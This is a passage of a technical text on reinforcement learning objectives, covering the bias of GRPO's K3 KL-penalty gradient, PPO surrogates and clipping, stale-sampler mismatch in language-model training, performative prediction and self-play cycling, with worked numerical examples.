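### The KL penalty

Many training recipes also penalize the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖ref) = the average of log(π(y)/ref(y)) over answers y drawn from the current policy π.

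The intended objective is J(θ) − β KL(π‖ref), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Swapping the two models gives a different quantity, KL(ref‖π), which averages log(ref(y)/π(y)) over answers drawn from the reference. (Most of this literature calls KL(π‖ref) the reverse KL, but some authors use that name for KL(ref‖π).)

GRPO estimates the penalty with a formula called K3. If r = ref(y)/π(y), then

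K3 = r − 1 − log r.

The average of r over the policy's own answers is 1, so the average of K3 is KL(π‖ref), as intended. But GRPO puts K3 in the loss, and the software differentiates it with the sampled answers held fixed. The result is (1 − r)∇log π(y). Its average over fresh samples from π is

Σ π(y)∇log π(y) − Σ π(y) × (ref(y)/π(y)) × ∇log π(y) = 0 − Σ ref(y)∇log π(y),

which is the gradient of KL(ref‖π). The estimate has the right value and the gradient of the wrong divergence.

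Vojnovic and Yun pointed this out in February 2025, and Tang and Munos's *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) independently describes it as a bug found in several open-source projects. In terms of the decoupled objective D(φ, θ), differentiating the loss gives only the derivative through the scored slot, while putting the penalty in the reward and taking no derivative through it gives only the derivative through the data slot.

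The two-action task shows how large the error can be. Suppose the policy picks the good action 90% of the time and the reference picks it 50% of the time. The simpler estimate K1 is just log(π/ref). The slopes with respect to θ are:

| Estimate | Scored slot (penalty in the loss) | Data slot (penalty in the reward) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| K3 | 0.400 | −0.202 | 0.198 |

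The correct slope is 0.198. GRPO's version pulls the policy back towards the reference about twice as hard as intended. Putting K1 in the reward is correct, but putting it in the loss has no effect on average and only adds noise. Putting K3 in the reward gives the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested these four options on language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and unstable with K1 in the loss, and it collapsed with K3 in the reward. K3 in the loss, which GRPO uses, was stable despite its bias, but K1 in the reward, which is unbiased, produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training topic.

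Another estimate, K2, is half the square of log(π/ref). *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that K2 has the wrong average value but gives the correct gradient when differentiated. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of K3 with the gradient of K2.

If each answer is a single action, GRPO's penalty still comes from a fixed function, but not the intended one. Vojnovic and Yun calculate where training then converges for a prompt with two possible answers. In the large-group limit with β = 0.5, if the reference model gives the right answer 1% of the time, the trained model gives it 80% of the time. With the intended penalty and the same weights on the marks, exact gradient ascent from 1% would stop at about 38%, though there is a second local maximum at 100%. Such a strong penalty is unusual. At β = 0.04, a default in one popular library, GRPO's formula gives at least 99.8% for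 any reference model that sometimes gives the right answer.

Real answers have many tokens, and GRPO applies the penalty to each token separately. Tang and Munos show that the result isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between whole answers, because it ignores how an early token affects the penalties on later ones. A two-token example shows that it can fail to be a gradient at all. Suppose the model writes a particular first token with probability p = σ(θ₁). If it does, it writes a particular second token with probability u = σ(θ₂), and otherwise it stops. If the reference gives both tokens a probability of 0.5, the expected gradient of the summed penalties is

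(p − 0.5, p(u − 0.5)).

The first component doesn't depend on θ₂, but the second depends on θ₁ through p. At p = 0.5 and u = 0.9, the cross-derivatives are 0 and 0.1. The update without γᵗ fails the symmetry test for the same reason.

The error matters little while the model stays close to the reference, where the two divergences nearly agree. For example, if the policy in the two-action task picks the good action 60% of the time, their slopes are 0.097 and 0.1. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with β = 0.001, GRPO's penalty and a correct per-token penalty gave a similar trade-off between reward and divergence. When they trained the same model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, starting far from its target, the K3 loss did little to reduce the intended divergence. The correct per-token gradient reduced it, and estimates that also counted the effect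 on later tokens reduced it faster.

DeepSeek has since corrected the per-token gradient. *DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies K3 by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model sampled it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) had pointed out that GRPO lacked this ratio. For fresh samples the ratio equals 1, so the value of the penalty doesn't change, but the ratio's derivative is ∇log π, which restores the data slot. In the two-action task, this adds the missing −0.202 to the 0.400. The correction is still per token, so it leaves out the effect on later tokens. DeepSeek also reports that a weak penalty or none can work better in some domains, such as mathematics.

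## Training on samples from an older copy of the model

Collecting fresh samples for every update is slow, so many programs take several steps on each batch or let one machine generate data while another trains. The data then come from an older version of the policy. J is still the same function of θ, but the expected update depends on the older parameters as well as on θ.

### Several steps on one batch

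Two widely used algorithms reuse their batches on purpose. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, introduced TRPO, and Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, followed it with PPO. Both collect a batch with the current parameters, store those parameters as θ_old, and then take steps that raise a surrogate objective. In its basic form the surrogate is

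L(θ) = J(θ_old) + Σ_s d_old(s) Σ_a π_θ(a|s) A_old(s, a),

where d_old and A_old are the state visits and advantages under the old policy. This is the exact formula for the difference in return between two policies, except that the old state visits stand in for the new ones, on which the learner has no data.

In the two-state task without discounting, J = pq, where p and q are the probabilities of choosing a1 in states 1 and 2. When both are 0.5, J is 0.25, and the advantage of a1 is 0.25 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2. If both probabilities rise to 0.9, the new policy's average advantage is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 in state 1 and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in state 2. The old policy reaches state 2 half the time, so the surrogate gain is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The new policy reaches it 90% of the time, so the true gain is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.56.

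If p changes by Δp and q by Δq, the true gain is 0.5Δp + 0.5Δq + ΔpΔq. The surrogate includes the first two terms but omits the product, which here is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. This omission doesn't affect the slope at θ_old, but over large steps the surrogate can overestimate or underestimate the gain. If a shared parameter raised p to 0.9 and lowered q to 0.2, the surrogate would rise by 0.05 while J fell by 0.07.

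While the learner works on one batch, its surrogate is a fixed function of θ. The next batch brings a new θ_old and a new surrogate:

| | Value at p = q = 0.5 | Value at p = q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate built at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Surrogate built at 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| J | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The two surrogates disagree about both policies, and each is right only about the policy that collected its data. J doesn't change between batches.

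A learner can increase J by optimizing a series of surrogates. Schulman and colleagues prove that subtracting a large enough penalty from each surrogate gives a lower bound on J that equals J at θ_old, so any step from θ_old that raises the bound also raises J. The penalty is 4εγ/(1 − γ)² times α², where ε is the largest advantage and α is the largest change in the action probabilities in any state.

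This guarantee allows only tiny steps. In the two-state task with γ = 0.9, raising both probabilities from 0.5 by x increases the surrogate by 0.9x, and the penalty is 180x², so the guaranteed gain is positive only if x is below 0.005. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and limits the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. A limit of 0.07, for example, would let both probabilities rise to about 0.68. The surrogate would then underestimate the true gain of 0.21 by about 0.03.

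### Clipping

PPO discourages large steps without solving a constrained problem. For each sampled action, let r be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximizes the average of

min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

where A is the estimated advantage, ε is now a setting such as 0.2, and the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range.

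For a batch collected at p = 0.5 in the two-state task, the ratio for a1 rises to 1.2 and the ratio for a2 falls to 0.8 when p reaches 0.6. Both terms are flat beyond that point, so the batch provides no gradient to raise p further. The same holds for q. If the learner stopped at the limit each time, p would reach 0.6, 0.72 and 0.864 after the first three batches and would pass 0.9 only with the fourth.

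Clipping removes the incentive to raise p above 0.6, but a large step can still overshoot. If p lands at 0.7, the clipped objective doesn't push it back to 0.6. But if other updates lower p to 0.3, the minimum selects the unclipped term and the samples still push p up. Schulman and colleagues designed the formula to ignore a change in the ratio only when the change would improve the surrogate.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale where 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is the best result. PPO with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, while versions with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged between 0.62 and 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because in one task training left the agent far worse than random.

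Because the surrogate depends on θ_old, two learners with identical parameters can have different expected updates. Suppose both have just passed p = q = 0.6. The surrogate's slope with respect to p is 0.6 for a learner with a new batch, the same as the slope of J, but 0 for a learner still using the batch from 0.5.

### Comparing the surrogate with the true return

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) measured how well the surrogate predicts the return in practice. They trained simulated robots with PPO and TRPO, paused training at several points, and moved the parameters a short way in the direction of the next step and in a random direction. At each set of parameters, they calculated the surrogate and estimated the true return from about a million state–action pairs.

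Early in training, the surrogate roughly agreed with the true return. Later, with the usual 2,000 or so state-action pairs per update, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the true return. Using far more data per update largely fixed this for TRPO but not for PPO, whose steps still tended to lower the return. Frozen state visits may not be the only cause, because the advantages came from a learned critic whose values were off by about 50% in one task.

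Ilyas and colleagues' estimates of the true return looked jagged when they used few episodes and fairly smooth when they used many. The jaggedness therefore came from sampling noise, not changes in J. Their gradient estimates from 2,000 state-action pairs were also poor, and some had zero or negative correlation with an estimate from ten million pairs, but the agents kept improving. *Cliff Diving* (2022) also plotted the return as a surface over the parameters, and set γ = 1 because of Nota and Thomas's result about the discounted update.

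Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, describe PPO as a true gradient step followed by increasingly biased ones. They prove that the error in the surrogate's gradient is at most a constant times the distance from θ_old. In the two-state task, the slope of J with respect to p is the current q, but the unclipped surrogate uses the old q, so the error is exactly the change in q.

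For exact gradients, a small enough learning rate η and K steps per batch, the smallest squared gradient norm of J reached during training has an upper bound with two parts. The first shrinks as the total number of steps grows. The second is proportional to η²(K − 1)(2K − 1), so it is zero when K = 1 and otherwise shrinks only if η or K is reduced. Extra steps per batch can still help when the learning rate is well below its ideal value, since they need no new data.

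A finite batch adds another bias. After the first step, the parameters depend on which episodes were in the batch, so later estimates from the same episodes no longer average out to the surrogate's gradient. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bounds this reuse bias along with the effects of policy drift and clipping. The bound on the reuse bias shrinks with larger batches, and the other two shrink as the policy stays closer to θ_old. With ε = 0.2, the bound on drift exceeds the bound on clipping once episodes are longer than 25 steps. These are upper bounds under strong assumptions, which don't cover PPO with unrestricted neural networks. Both analyses also keep the factor γᵗ that most PPO implementations omit.

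### Two sources of mismatch in language-model training

Language model training commonly uses the same surrogate. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats it as an approximation that matches the true improvement in value and gradient only at the policy that produced the samples. In large systems, though, the samples may come from a different policy than the one the trainer has recorded.

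These systems usually generate answers with an inference engine built for speed and calculate gradients with a separate training program. The engine may use lower numerical precision or add numbers in a different order, so it can assign slightly different probabilities to tokens than the trainer does, even with identical weights. Its weights may also be older than the trainer's, because many systems let the engine keep generating while the trainer updates the weights.

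Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two effects by running the trainer's own arithmetic on the sampler's weights. For each sampled token,

log(trainer now / sampler) = log(trainer now / trainer at the sampler's weights) + log(trainer at the sampler's weights / sampler).

They call the first term on the right the policy lag and the second the numerical discrepancy. Suppose the sampler gave a token a probability of 24%, the trainer would have given it 25% with the same weights, and the trainer gives it 30% with its current weights. The total ratio is 1.25, the product of 1.2 from the policy lag and about 1.04 from the numerical discrepancy.

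Their main experiments were small. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, for 40 steps on Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target. Each step used 64 problems with eight answers each, and they ran every configuration three times. One sampler had current weights but stored them as 8-bit numbers. The stale sampler was updated only every 64 steps, so it kept its initial weights for the whole run.

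The model began with an accuracy of 8.2% on test problems, and ordinary on-policy training raised it to 46.5%. The other runs ended as follows:

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Importance sampling here multiplies each token's term by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, capped at 2. Score centering subtracts the average log-derivative under the sampler from each token's log-derivative. Either correction alone recovered most or all of the accuracy lost with the 8-bit sampler. With the stale sampler, using both corrections still fell well short of on-policy training, and using neither left the model worse than it was before training.

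### Why the lag feeds on itself

A constant reward has no effect on the average update when the samples are fresh, because the log-derivatives average to zero. With another sampler they don't. Suppose an answer already contains a mistake, so that both possible next tokens lead to failure and have an advantage of −1. The choice makes no difference, and the true gradient is zero. But if the sampler picks the first token with probability 0.5 and the trainer with probability p = σ(θ), the expected update is

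−1 × [0.5(1 − p) − 0.5p] = p − 0.5.

If updates elsewhere have moved p to 0.6, this update pushes p up further at a rate of 0.1. At p = 0.9, the rate is 0.4. The trainer moves away from the sampler, which makes the next push stronger. If both tokens had an advantage of +1, the trainer would instead move back towards the sampler.

Subtracting the average reward for the prompt, as GRPO does, doesn't prevent this. The advantages then average to zero over whole answers, but usually not over the answers that share a given beginning. That average tends to be negative if the beginning contains an error and positive if it is promising. Li and colleagues call the resulting part of the update the drift. Score centering removes it, and the update in the example becomes zero.

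Centering doesn't remove all the bias. Now suppose the first token is right and the second is wrong, with advantages that differ by 1. The correct slope is p(1 − p), which shrinks as the trainer learns to pick the first token. The centered update uses the sampler's probabilities instead, so its slope stays at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is about 25 times too large at p = 0.99. The update keeps suppressing a wrong token that the trainer would hardly ever produce. This does no harm in the example, but in a neural network the same weights affect many other choices.

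Bias of this kind grows with the distance between trainer and sampler, and it adds to that distance. Li and colleagues write the process as

Δ_{k+1} ≈ Δ_k + η(g_k − MΔ_k),

where Δ_k is the trainer's total movement since it last copied its weights to the sampler, g_k is the on-policy gradient and −MΔ_k is the bias. In directions where M is negative, the bias pushes the trainer the way it has already gone, so the movement feeds itself until the next copy. In directions where M is positive, the bias holds the trainer back.

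The measurements fit this account. With score centering, the bias grew in proportion to the distance moved and reached 2.5 times the gradient noise by step 40, while with importance sampling it stayed within the noise. The extra movement under score centering grew faster than linearly in all six fits (three runs at each of two learning rates), as expected from a feedback loop. A constant bias would have produced linear growth.

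The numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token, or a 2% difference in probability, while the stale sampler's policy lag grew about a hundredfold. If the 8-bit sampler receives new weights at every step and its arithmetic doesn't change, its errors depend only on the current weights. The expected update is then still a function F(θ), though not the gradient of J.

With a stale sampler, no such F(θ) exists, because the expected update depends on the sampler's old weights as well as on θ. In on-policy training without a critic, sampling noise can make two runs drift apart, but if they reach the same θ, their expected updates are the same. Two trainers with the same θ but different stale samplers have different expected updates, so the learner's history introduces bias as well as noise. Larger batches would only make the estimate of the difference between their expected updates more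 precise.

PPO's clipping helps only if the ratio it clips measures the lag between the trainer and the sampler. In Li and colleagues' PPO runs, the ratio compared the trainer's current weights with its weights at the start of each batch, although much older weights had generated the answers. The clip therefore limited movement within a batch but not the accumulated lag, and accuracy fell to 0% with the stale sampler. Other researchers have reported that PPO can tolerate stale samples. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to which older policy the ratio uses.

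### What exact reweighting restores

Applying the reweighting identity from the two-action task to whole episodes removes all of this bias. In the two-state task, let the old policy have p = q = 0.5 and the new one p = q = 0.9. A successful episode contains two choices of a1, each with ratio 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so its weight is 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24. The old policy succeeds 25% of the time, and 0.25 × 3.24 = 0.81, which is J for the new policy. Multiplying the two ratios adds the 0.16 that the surrogate left out. Applying the same weights to the REINFORCE estimate gives ∇J, however old the data is.

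But the weights become very uneven. In this example, 1,000 old episodes are about as useful as 374 equally weighted ones, by the usual formula for effective sample size. A language model's answer may have 1,000 tokens, and its weight is the product of 1,000 ratios. If each ratio on its own would reduce the effective sample size by only 1%, and the ratios were independent, their product would reduce it by a factor of about 23,000. A single answer with a very large weight could then determine the whole update.

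PPO avoids the product by keeping one ratio per step and clipping it, which reduces noise but brings back the bias. Döring and colleagues point out that exact reweighting would also require the advantages under the new policy, which the standard estimates from old episodes don't provide.

Even single-token ratios can become too uneven. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the stale sampler and importance sampling, the effective sample size fell below half of the batch at step 11, and the model began to diverge from on-policy training. Its accuracy fell from 33.4% at the start to 0.5% at the end, while on-policy training ended at 57.6%.

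Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) note in *ASymPO* that, to compute the ratios, the system must also record the sampler's probability for each token, match it to the right version of the weights and keep the two programs' arithmetic consistent. They propose a method that needs none of this information. Stale wrong answers can become very unlikely under the current model, and their large negative log-probabilities then dominate the loss. The method divides each answer's term by the size of its average log-probability, which balances right and wrong answers. It doesn't restore the gradient of J, because it leaves the old sampling frequencies uncorrected.

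Reweighting samples cannot make up for ones that never appear. Li and colleagues' method applies centering to the numerical discrepancy and clipping to the lag. When the sampler's weights were not refreshed, two of the method's three runs on the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell below their starting accuracy and produced very short answers. A check of the sampler's text found nothing unusual. In the trainer's own answers, about 90% of the change, measured by KL divergence, was on tokens that the initial model gave a probability below one in a thousand. The sampler almost never produced those tokens, so the training data contained almost no evidence against them.

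The full method copies the trainer's weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below half. In each of the three runs, one copy in 40 steps was enough to prevent the collapse, and average accuracy reached 51.9%. On the smaller model, the method was no better than importance sampling with centering. It also took 113 seconds per step on the larger model, compared with 50 for on-policy training, although an avoidable calculation took up part of that time.

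Keeping the sampler's initial weights throughout training is a severe test. Li and colleagues also trained the larger model while sending new weights to the sampler after every step, so each token came from weights at most four versions old. Accuracy still fell to zero without any correction. In single runs, it reached 56.8% with on-policy training, 55.9% with their method and 52.9% with importance sampling.

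## When the data source, the opponent or the reward responds to the learner

In the set-ups so far, changing the policy changed what the agent saw and did, but not the rules of the task. Sometimes the rules change too, as when borrowers adapt to a lender's model, an opponent learns from its losses, or a bonus shrinks each time the agent collects it. If the response depends only on the current θ, the objective is still a fixed function of θ, though the usual update may leave out part of its gradient. If the response also depends on something else, such as an opponent's parameters or earlier training, θ alone no longer determines the objective.

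### A predictor that changes its population

The self-fulfilling predictor that settled at 0.27 instead of 0.4 comes from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that began the line of research of the same name. A feature x is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The model predicts that the outcome is 1 with probability 1/2 + θx, and once people have responded to the model, the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* reuses the example, with the outcome being whether an applicant repays a loan.

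A model's expected squared error on the population it creates is

¼ + (1 − 2ε)θ² − 2μθ.

This is a fixed function of θ, with its minimum at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). For μ = ε = 0.2, that is θ = 0.333, where the error is 0.1833.

Most organizations would instead retrain the model whenever the data shifted. The best fit to data collected under θ is μ + εθ, so retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248, approaching μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the error is 0.1875. Starting from the best model doesn't help, because retraining moves θ from 0.333 to 0.267 and then to 0.253.

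At θ = 0.25 the scored slot has a slope of 0, so no other model would do better on the current data. The data slot, which retraining ignores, has a slope of −0.1, so a larger θ would make the outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the error through the scored slot "learning" and reducing it through the data slot "steering". They call a model that retraining leaves unchanged "performatively stable", and compare it to an echo chamber because nothing in its data gives a reason to change it.

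Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the loss is smooth and its upward curvature is large enough relative to how sharply the data respond to the model. In the example, each round of retraining multiplies the distance from 0.25 by ε. A stable point is close to the best model when the data respond weakly, but it can be far away when they respond strongly.

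With more than one parameter, retraining by small gradient steps may not follow the gradient of any function. Suppose a model uses two independent features, with one parameter for each, and relying more on the first feature strengthens the second's association with the outcome, but not the other way round. The second parameter's update then depends on the first parameter, but the first's update doesn't depend on the second. The cross-derivatives of the update therefore differ, so it isn't a gradient, although the true error is still a fixed function of both parameters.

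The learner can't simply use the log-derivative trick, as REINFORCE does, because the trick requires the log-derivative of the data's probability. In an ordinary task, θ affects that probability only through the policy, which the agent knows. Here θ affects it through the borrowers' behaviour, so the learner would have to know ε, which it could find by experiment. The measured link between x and the outcome is 0.2 when the lender deploys θ = 0 and 0.25 when it deploys θ = 0.25, so ε = 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. Cyffers and colleagues describe an existing method of this kind, which deploys random models to estimate the response and then minimizes the estimated error. Their own method requires knowing how the population shifts, but not its original distribution.

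It is also harder to check that a model is the best than that it is stable. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that data from one deployment are enough to confirm stability. To confirm that a model is the best, the lender has to know how every other model would do on the population that its own deployment would create.

### Policies that change the rules of the task

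In reinforcement learning, the policy can also change the transition probabilities and the rewards. A traffic-routing policy, for example, changes how congested the roads are. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced this setting.

The policy gradient theorem assumes that the transition probabilities don't depend on θ, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes. When they do, a learner using the theorem leaves out part of the gradient.

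The two-state task shows the cost. Let p and q again be the probabilities of choosing a1 in states 1 and 2, without discounting. Now suppose a1 in state 1 is a road that clogs up as the policy uses it more, so that it leads to state 2 with probability 1 − 0.8p and otherwise ends the episode. The average return is

J = p(1 − 0.8p)q.

With q = 1, J is highest at p = 0.625, where it is 0.3125. The slope of J with respect to p is (1 − 1.6p)q, but the standard theorem holds the road's condition fixed and gives (1 − 0.8p)q. This is always positive, so the learner keeps raising p towards 1, where J is only 0.2. The policy at p = 1 is stable because even a road that works 20% of the time is better than a2, which never earns a reward. The standard update also fails the symmetry test, because one of its cross-derivatives has the factor 1 − 0.8p where the other has 1 − 1.6p.

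*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to such tasks by adding two terms, the gradient of the reward and the gradient of the log-transition probability multiplied by the transition's effect on the return. In the clogged-road task, the log-transition probability into state 2 has derivative −0.8/(1 − 0.8p), the value of state 2 is q, and the agent gets there with probability p(1 − 0.8p). The product of these three is −0.8pq, the amount missing from the standard slope.

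The multiplier has to be the value of the state the agent reaches. One version of the paper prints the advantage of the chosen action instead, but that advantage doesn't depend on which state the action leads to, so the transition term would average to zero for the same reason a baseline term does.

Basu and colleagues tested their algorithm on an 8 × 8 grid where a second agent can override the learner's moves and adapts to the learner's policy. After 1,000 rounds, their policy had a value of about 18. The original retraining method stayed near 0, and a later one from *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) reached about 5. The theoretical guarantee is much weaker than this result suggests, because it allows a shortfall on the order of 1/(1 − γ), which is also the order of the largest possible return. The algorithm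 also needs a differentiable model of how the environment responds, and few real learners have one.

Most earlier work sought a stable policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual approach as holding the environment fixed during each round of training, which leads to a stable but suboptimal policy. Even a stable policy may not exist if a small policy change can suddenly change the environment. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore considers mixtures, where the learner draws one of several policies at the start of each episode.

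Mandal calls a single policy locally stable if the standard policy gradient, with the environment held fixed, offers no direction of improvement, and extends the definition to mixtures of policies. However the environment responds, a simple learning rule produces mixtures whose gap from local stability shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. But local stability weights each state by how often the deployed policies visit it, so it can miss a better policy that would spend its time in other states. Mandal constructs a task, a chain of states that the agent must survive, in which some mixture is exactly locally stable but no mixture is globally stable, because for every mixture some other policy would do substantially better in the same environments. When the environment responds to the policy, the standard update can therefore stop at a point that is not the best policy.

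### Two players learning at once

An opponent that adapts also changes the learner's environment. In self-play, where a program trains against a copy of itself or another learner, the opponent has its own parameters and update, so we can study both players together.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the choices agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the opponent gets the reverse. Suppose the matcher picks heads with probability p = σ(x) and the opponent with probability q = σ(y). The matcher's expected payoff is (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and the opponent's is the negative of this. If each player follows the slope of its own payoff, the joint update is

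F(x, y) = (2σ′(x)(2q − 1), −2σ′(y)(2p − 1)).

At p = q = 0.5, the derivative of the first component of F with respect to y is 4 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.25, and the derivative of the second component with respect to x is −0.25. Because these derivatives differ, F isn't the gradient of any function of x and y.

The matcher's payoff is a fixed function of both parameters, but not of x alone. When the opponent picks heads 90% of the time, the matcher's payoff rises with x. When the opponent picks heads 10% of the time, the same landscape is upside down, and at 50% it is flat. Following the two players from p = 0.9 and q = 0.5 shows the effect:

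| Matcher picks heads | Opponent picks heads | Update to x | Update to y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 0 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 10% | −0.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 50% | 0 | +0.4 |
| 50% | 90% | +0.4 | 0 |

The opponent moves towards tails to avoid a matcher who favours heads. The matcher follows, the opponent turns back to heads, and after a full lap both players are where they started. With exact, continuous updates, the quantity

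1/(p(1 − p)) + 1/(q(1 − q))

never changes. It is smallest at equal odds, the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its policy alone. Players who start anywhere else keep circling at the same level and never reach it. Over a lap, each player picks heads half the time and neither wins anything on average.

*Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) proves that such a constant exists for a broader class of games, in which each player's parameters feed into a function like the sigmoid here. Unequal learning rates stretch the loops along the faster player's axis but don't stop the circling, according to *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019).

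Steps of finite size make matters worse by sending the players spiralling away from equilibrium. Written in terms of x and y, the constant is 4 + 2cosh x + 2cosh y. Because this function is bowl-shaped, each simultaneous step, which is tangent to a level curve, ends outside that curve. Near the centre, with a step size of 0.1, the loop widens by about 8% per lap.

Having two learners isn't enough to cause circling, which disappears if both players win when their choices agree. Each player's landscape still flips when the other changes sides, but both cross-derivatives are now 0.25. The joint update is the gradient of (2p − 1)(2q − 1), and from almost any start the players settle on the same side. Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, split the matrix of derivatives in any game into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. If only the symmetric part is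 present, training is ordinary gradient ascent on a joint function. The antisymmetric part produces rotation, and most games have both parts.

### Playing against a copy of oneself

In self-play, a single set of parameters plays both sides. Let the decoupled objective D(φ, θ) be the score of player θ against opponent φ, counting a win as positive and a loss as negative. In a symmetric game, a player's average score against an exact copy of itself is zero, so J(θ) = D(θ, θ) = 0 for every θ. J is a fixed function, but its gradient is zero everywhere, so it can't guide learning. Self-play makes progress only because it ignores the opponent's dependence on θ and improves the player against an opponent that it treats as given.

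Whether following this partial gradient climbs a fixed function depends on the game. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, call a game transitive if every player has a rating f and the score is the difference in ratings, f(θ) − f(φ). The self-play update is then ∇f(θ), whoever the opponent is. In the Elo system used in chess, the probability of winning is a sigmoid of the rating difference. The self-play update is then a constant multiple of ∇f(θ), because the learner and its copy always have the same rating. Self-play therefore climbs a fixed function in such a game, even though its opponent keeps improving. Under Elo, training against a fixed weak opponent would follow the same direction, but the gradient would shrink once the learner almost always won.

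Rock-paper-scissors has no such rating. Balduzzi and colleagues model such games with two-parameter players, where player θ scores θ₁φ₂ − θ₂φ₁ against player φ. The self-play update is (θ₂, −θ₁), a pure rotation. Each new version beats the one before it, but none is better overall, because every player's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues also prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, so self-play can improve a player's overall skill while also cycling through strategies.

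### Measuring progress and stopping the rotation

We can recover a fixed objective for one player by assuming the worst possible opponent. In matching pennies, the matcher's payoff is then −|2p − 1|, which depends only on x and peaks at equal odds. A policy's exploitability is how much less it earns against such an opponent than at equilibrium. Ordinary self-play doesn't follow the gradient of this function, because the actual opponent is seldom the worst possible one.

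The difference matters when developers choose which policy to keep. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) discusses fictitious play, in which each player gives the best reply to the other's average past behaviour. In matching pennies, the current policy is always pure heads or pure tails, so every checkpoint, including the last, has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. The average policy's exploitability approaches zero. *GARIP* (2026) notes that deep reinforcement learning usually keeps the last network anyway, because averaging the parameters of networks isn't the same as averaging their behaviour. Neural fictitious self-play avoids this problem by training another network to imitate the agent's past play.

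Another remedy is to pull each policy towards a reference. If we subtract 0.05x and 0.05y from the two updates in matching pennies, the loop near the centre shrinks by about 70% per lap, and the players converge. The cross-derivatives are still 0.25 and −0.25, so this update also reaches a good policy without being a gradient. The pull is towards equal odds, which is the equilibrium of this game. In other games, a fixed pull towards random play moves the resting point away from the equilibrium.

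Some methods therefore move the reference during training, for example by periodically resetting it to the current policy. The expected update then also depends on an older policy, much as it does with an outdated sampler. A fixed reference can still work well. *EMAgnet* (2026) cites experiments on five large games with hidden information, where PPO with a strong pull towards random play matched or beat more elaborate methods.

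A version of this problem arises in language-model training when an answer's reward is the probability that people prefer it to another answer, because the reward then depends on the policy that wrote the other answer. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a symmetric game with a penalty for moving away from a reference model. It replaces the best response to the current policy with a single gradient step and solves a series of such games.

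### When the past matters

If the objective's value at θ depends on how training reached θ, we can recover a fixed function by adding the variables that record the effects of past training as arguments alongside θ. These are the reward model's parameters for a learned reward, the visit counts for a novelty bonus, and the state of the environment when there are no resets. The learner still adjusts only θ directly, and the other variables change by their own rules, so the combined update usually isn't a gradient.

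**Retrained reward models.** Developers often train a language model on the scores of a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgements, and then refit the reward model to the language model's new answers. Each refit changes the scores that the language model is trained to maximize, even if human judgements, and therefore the true J, stay the same.

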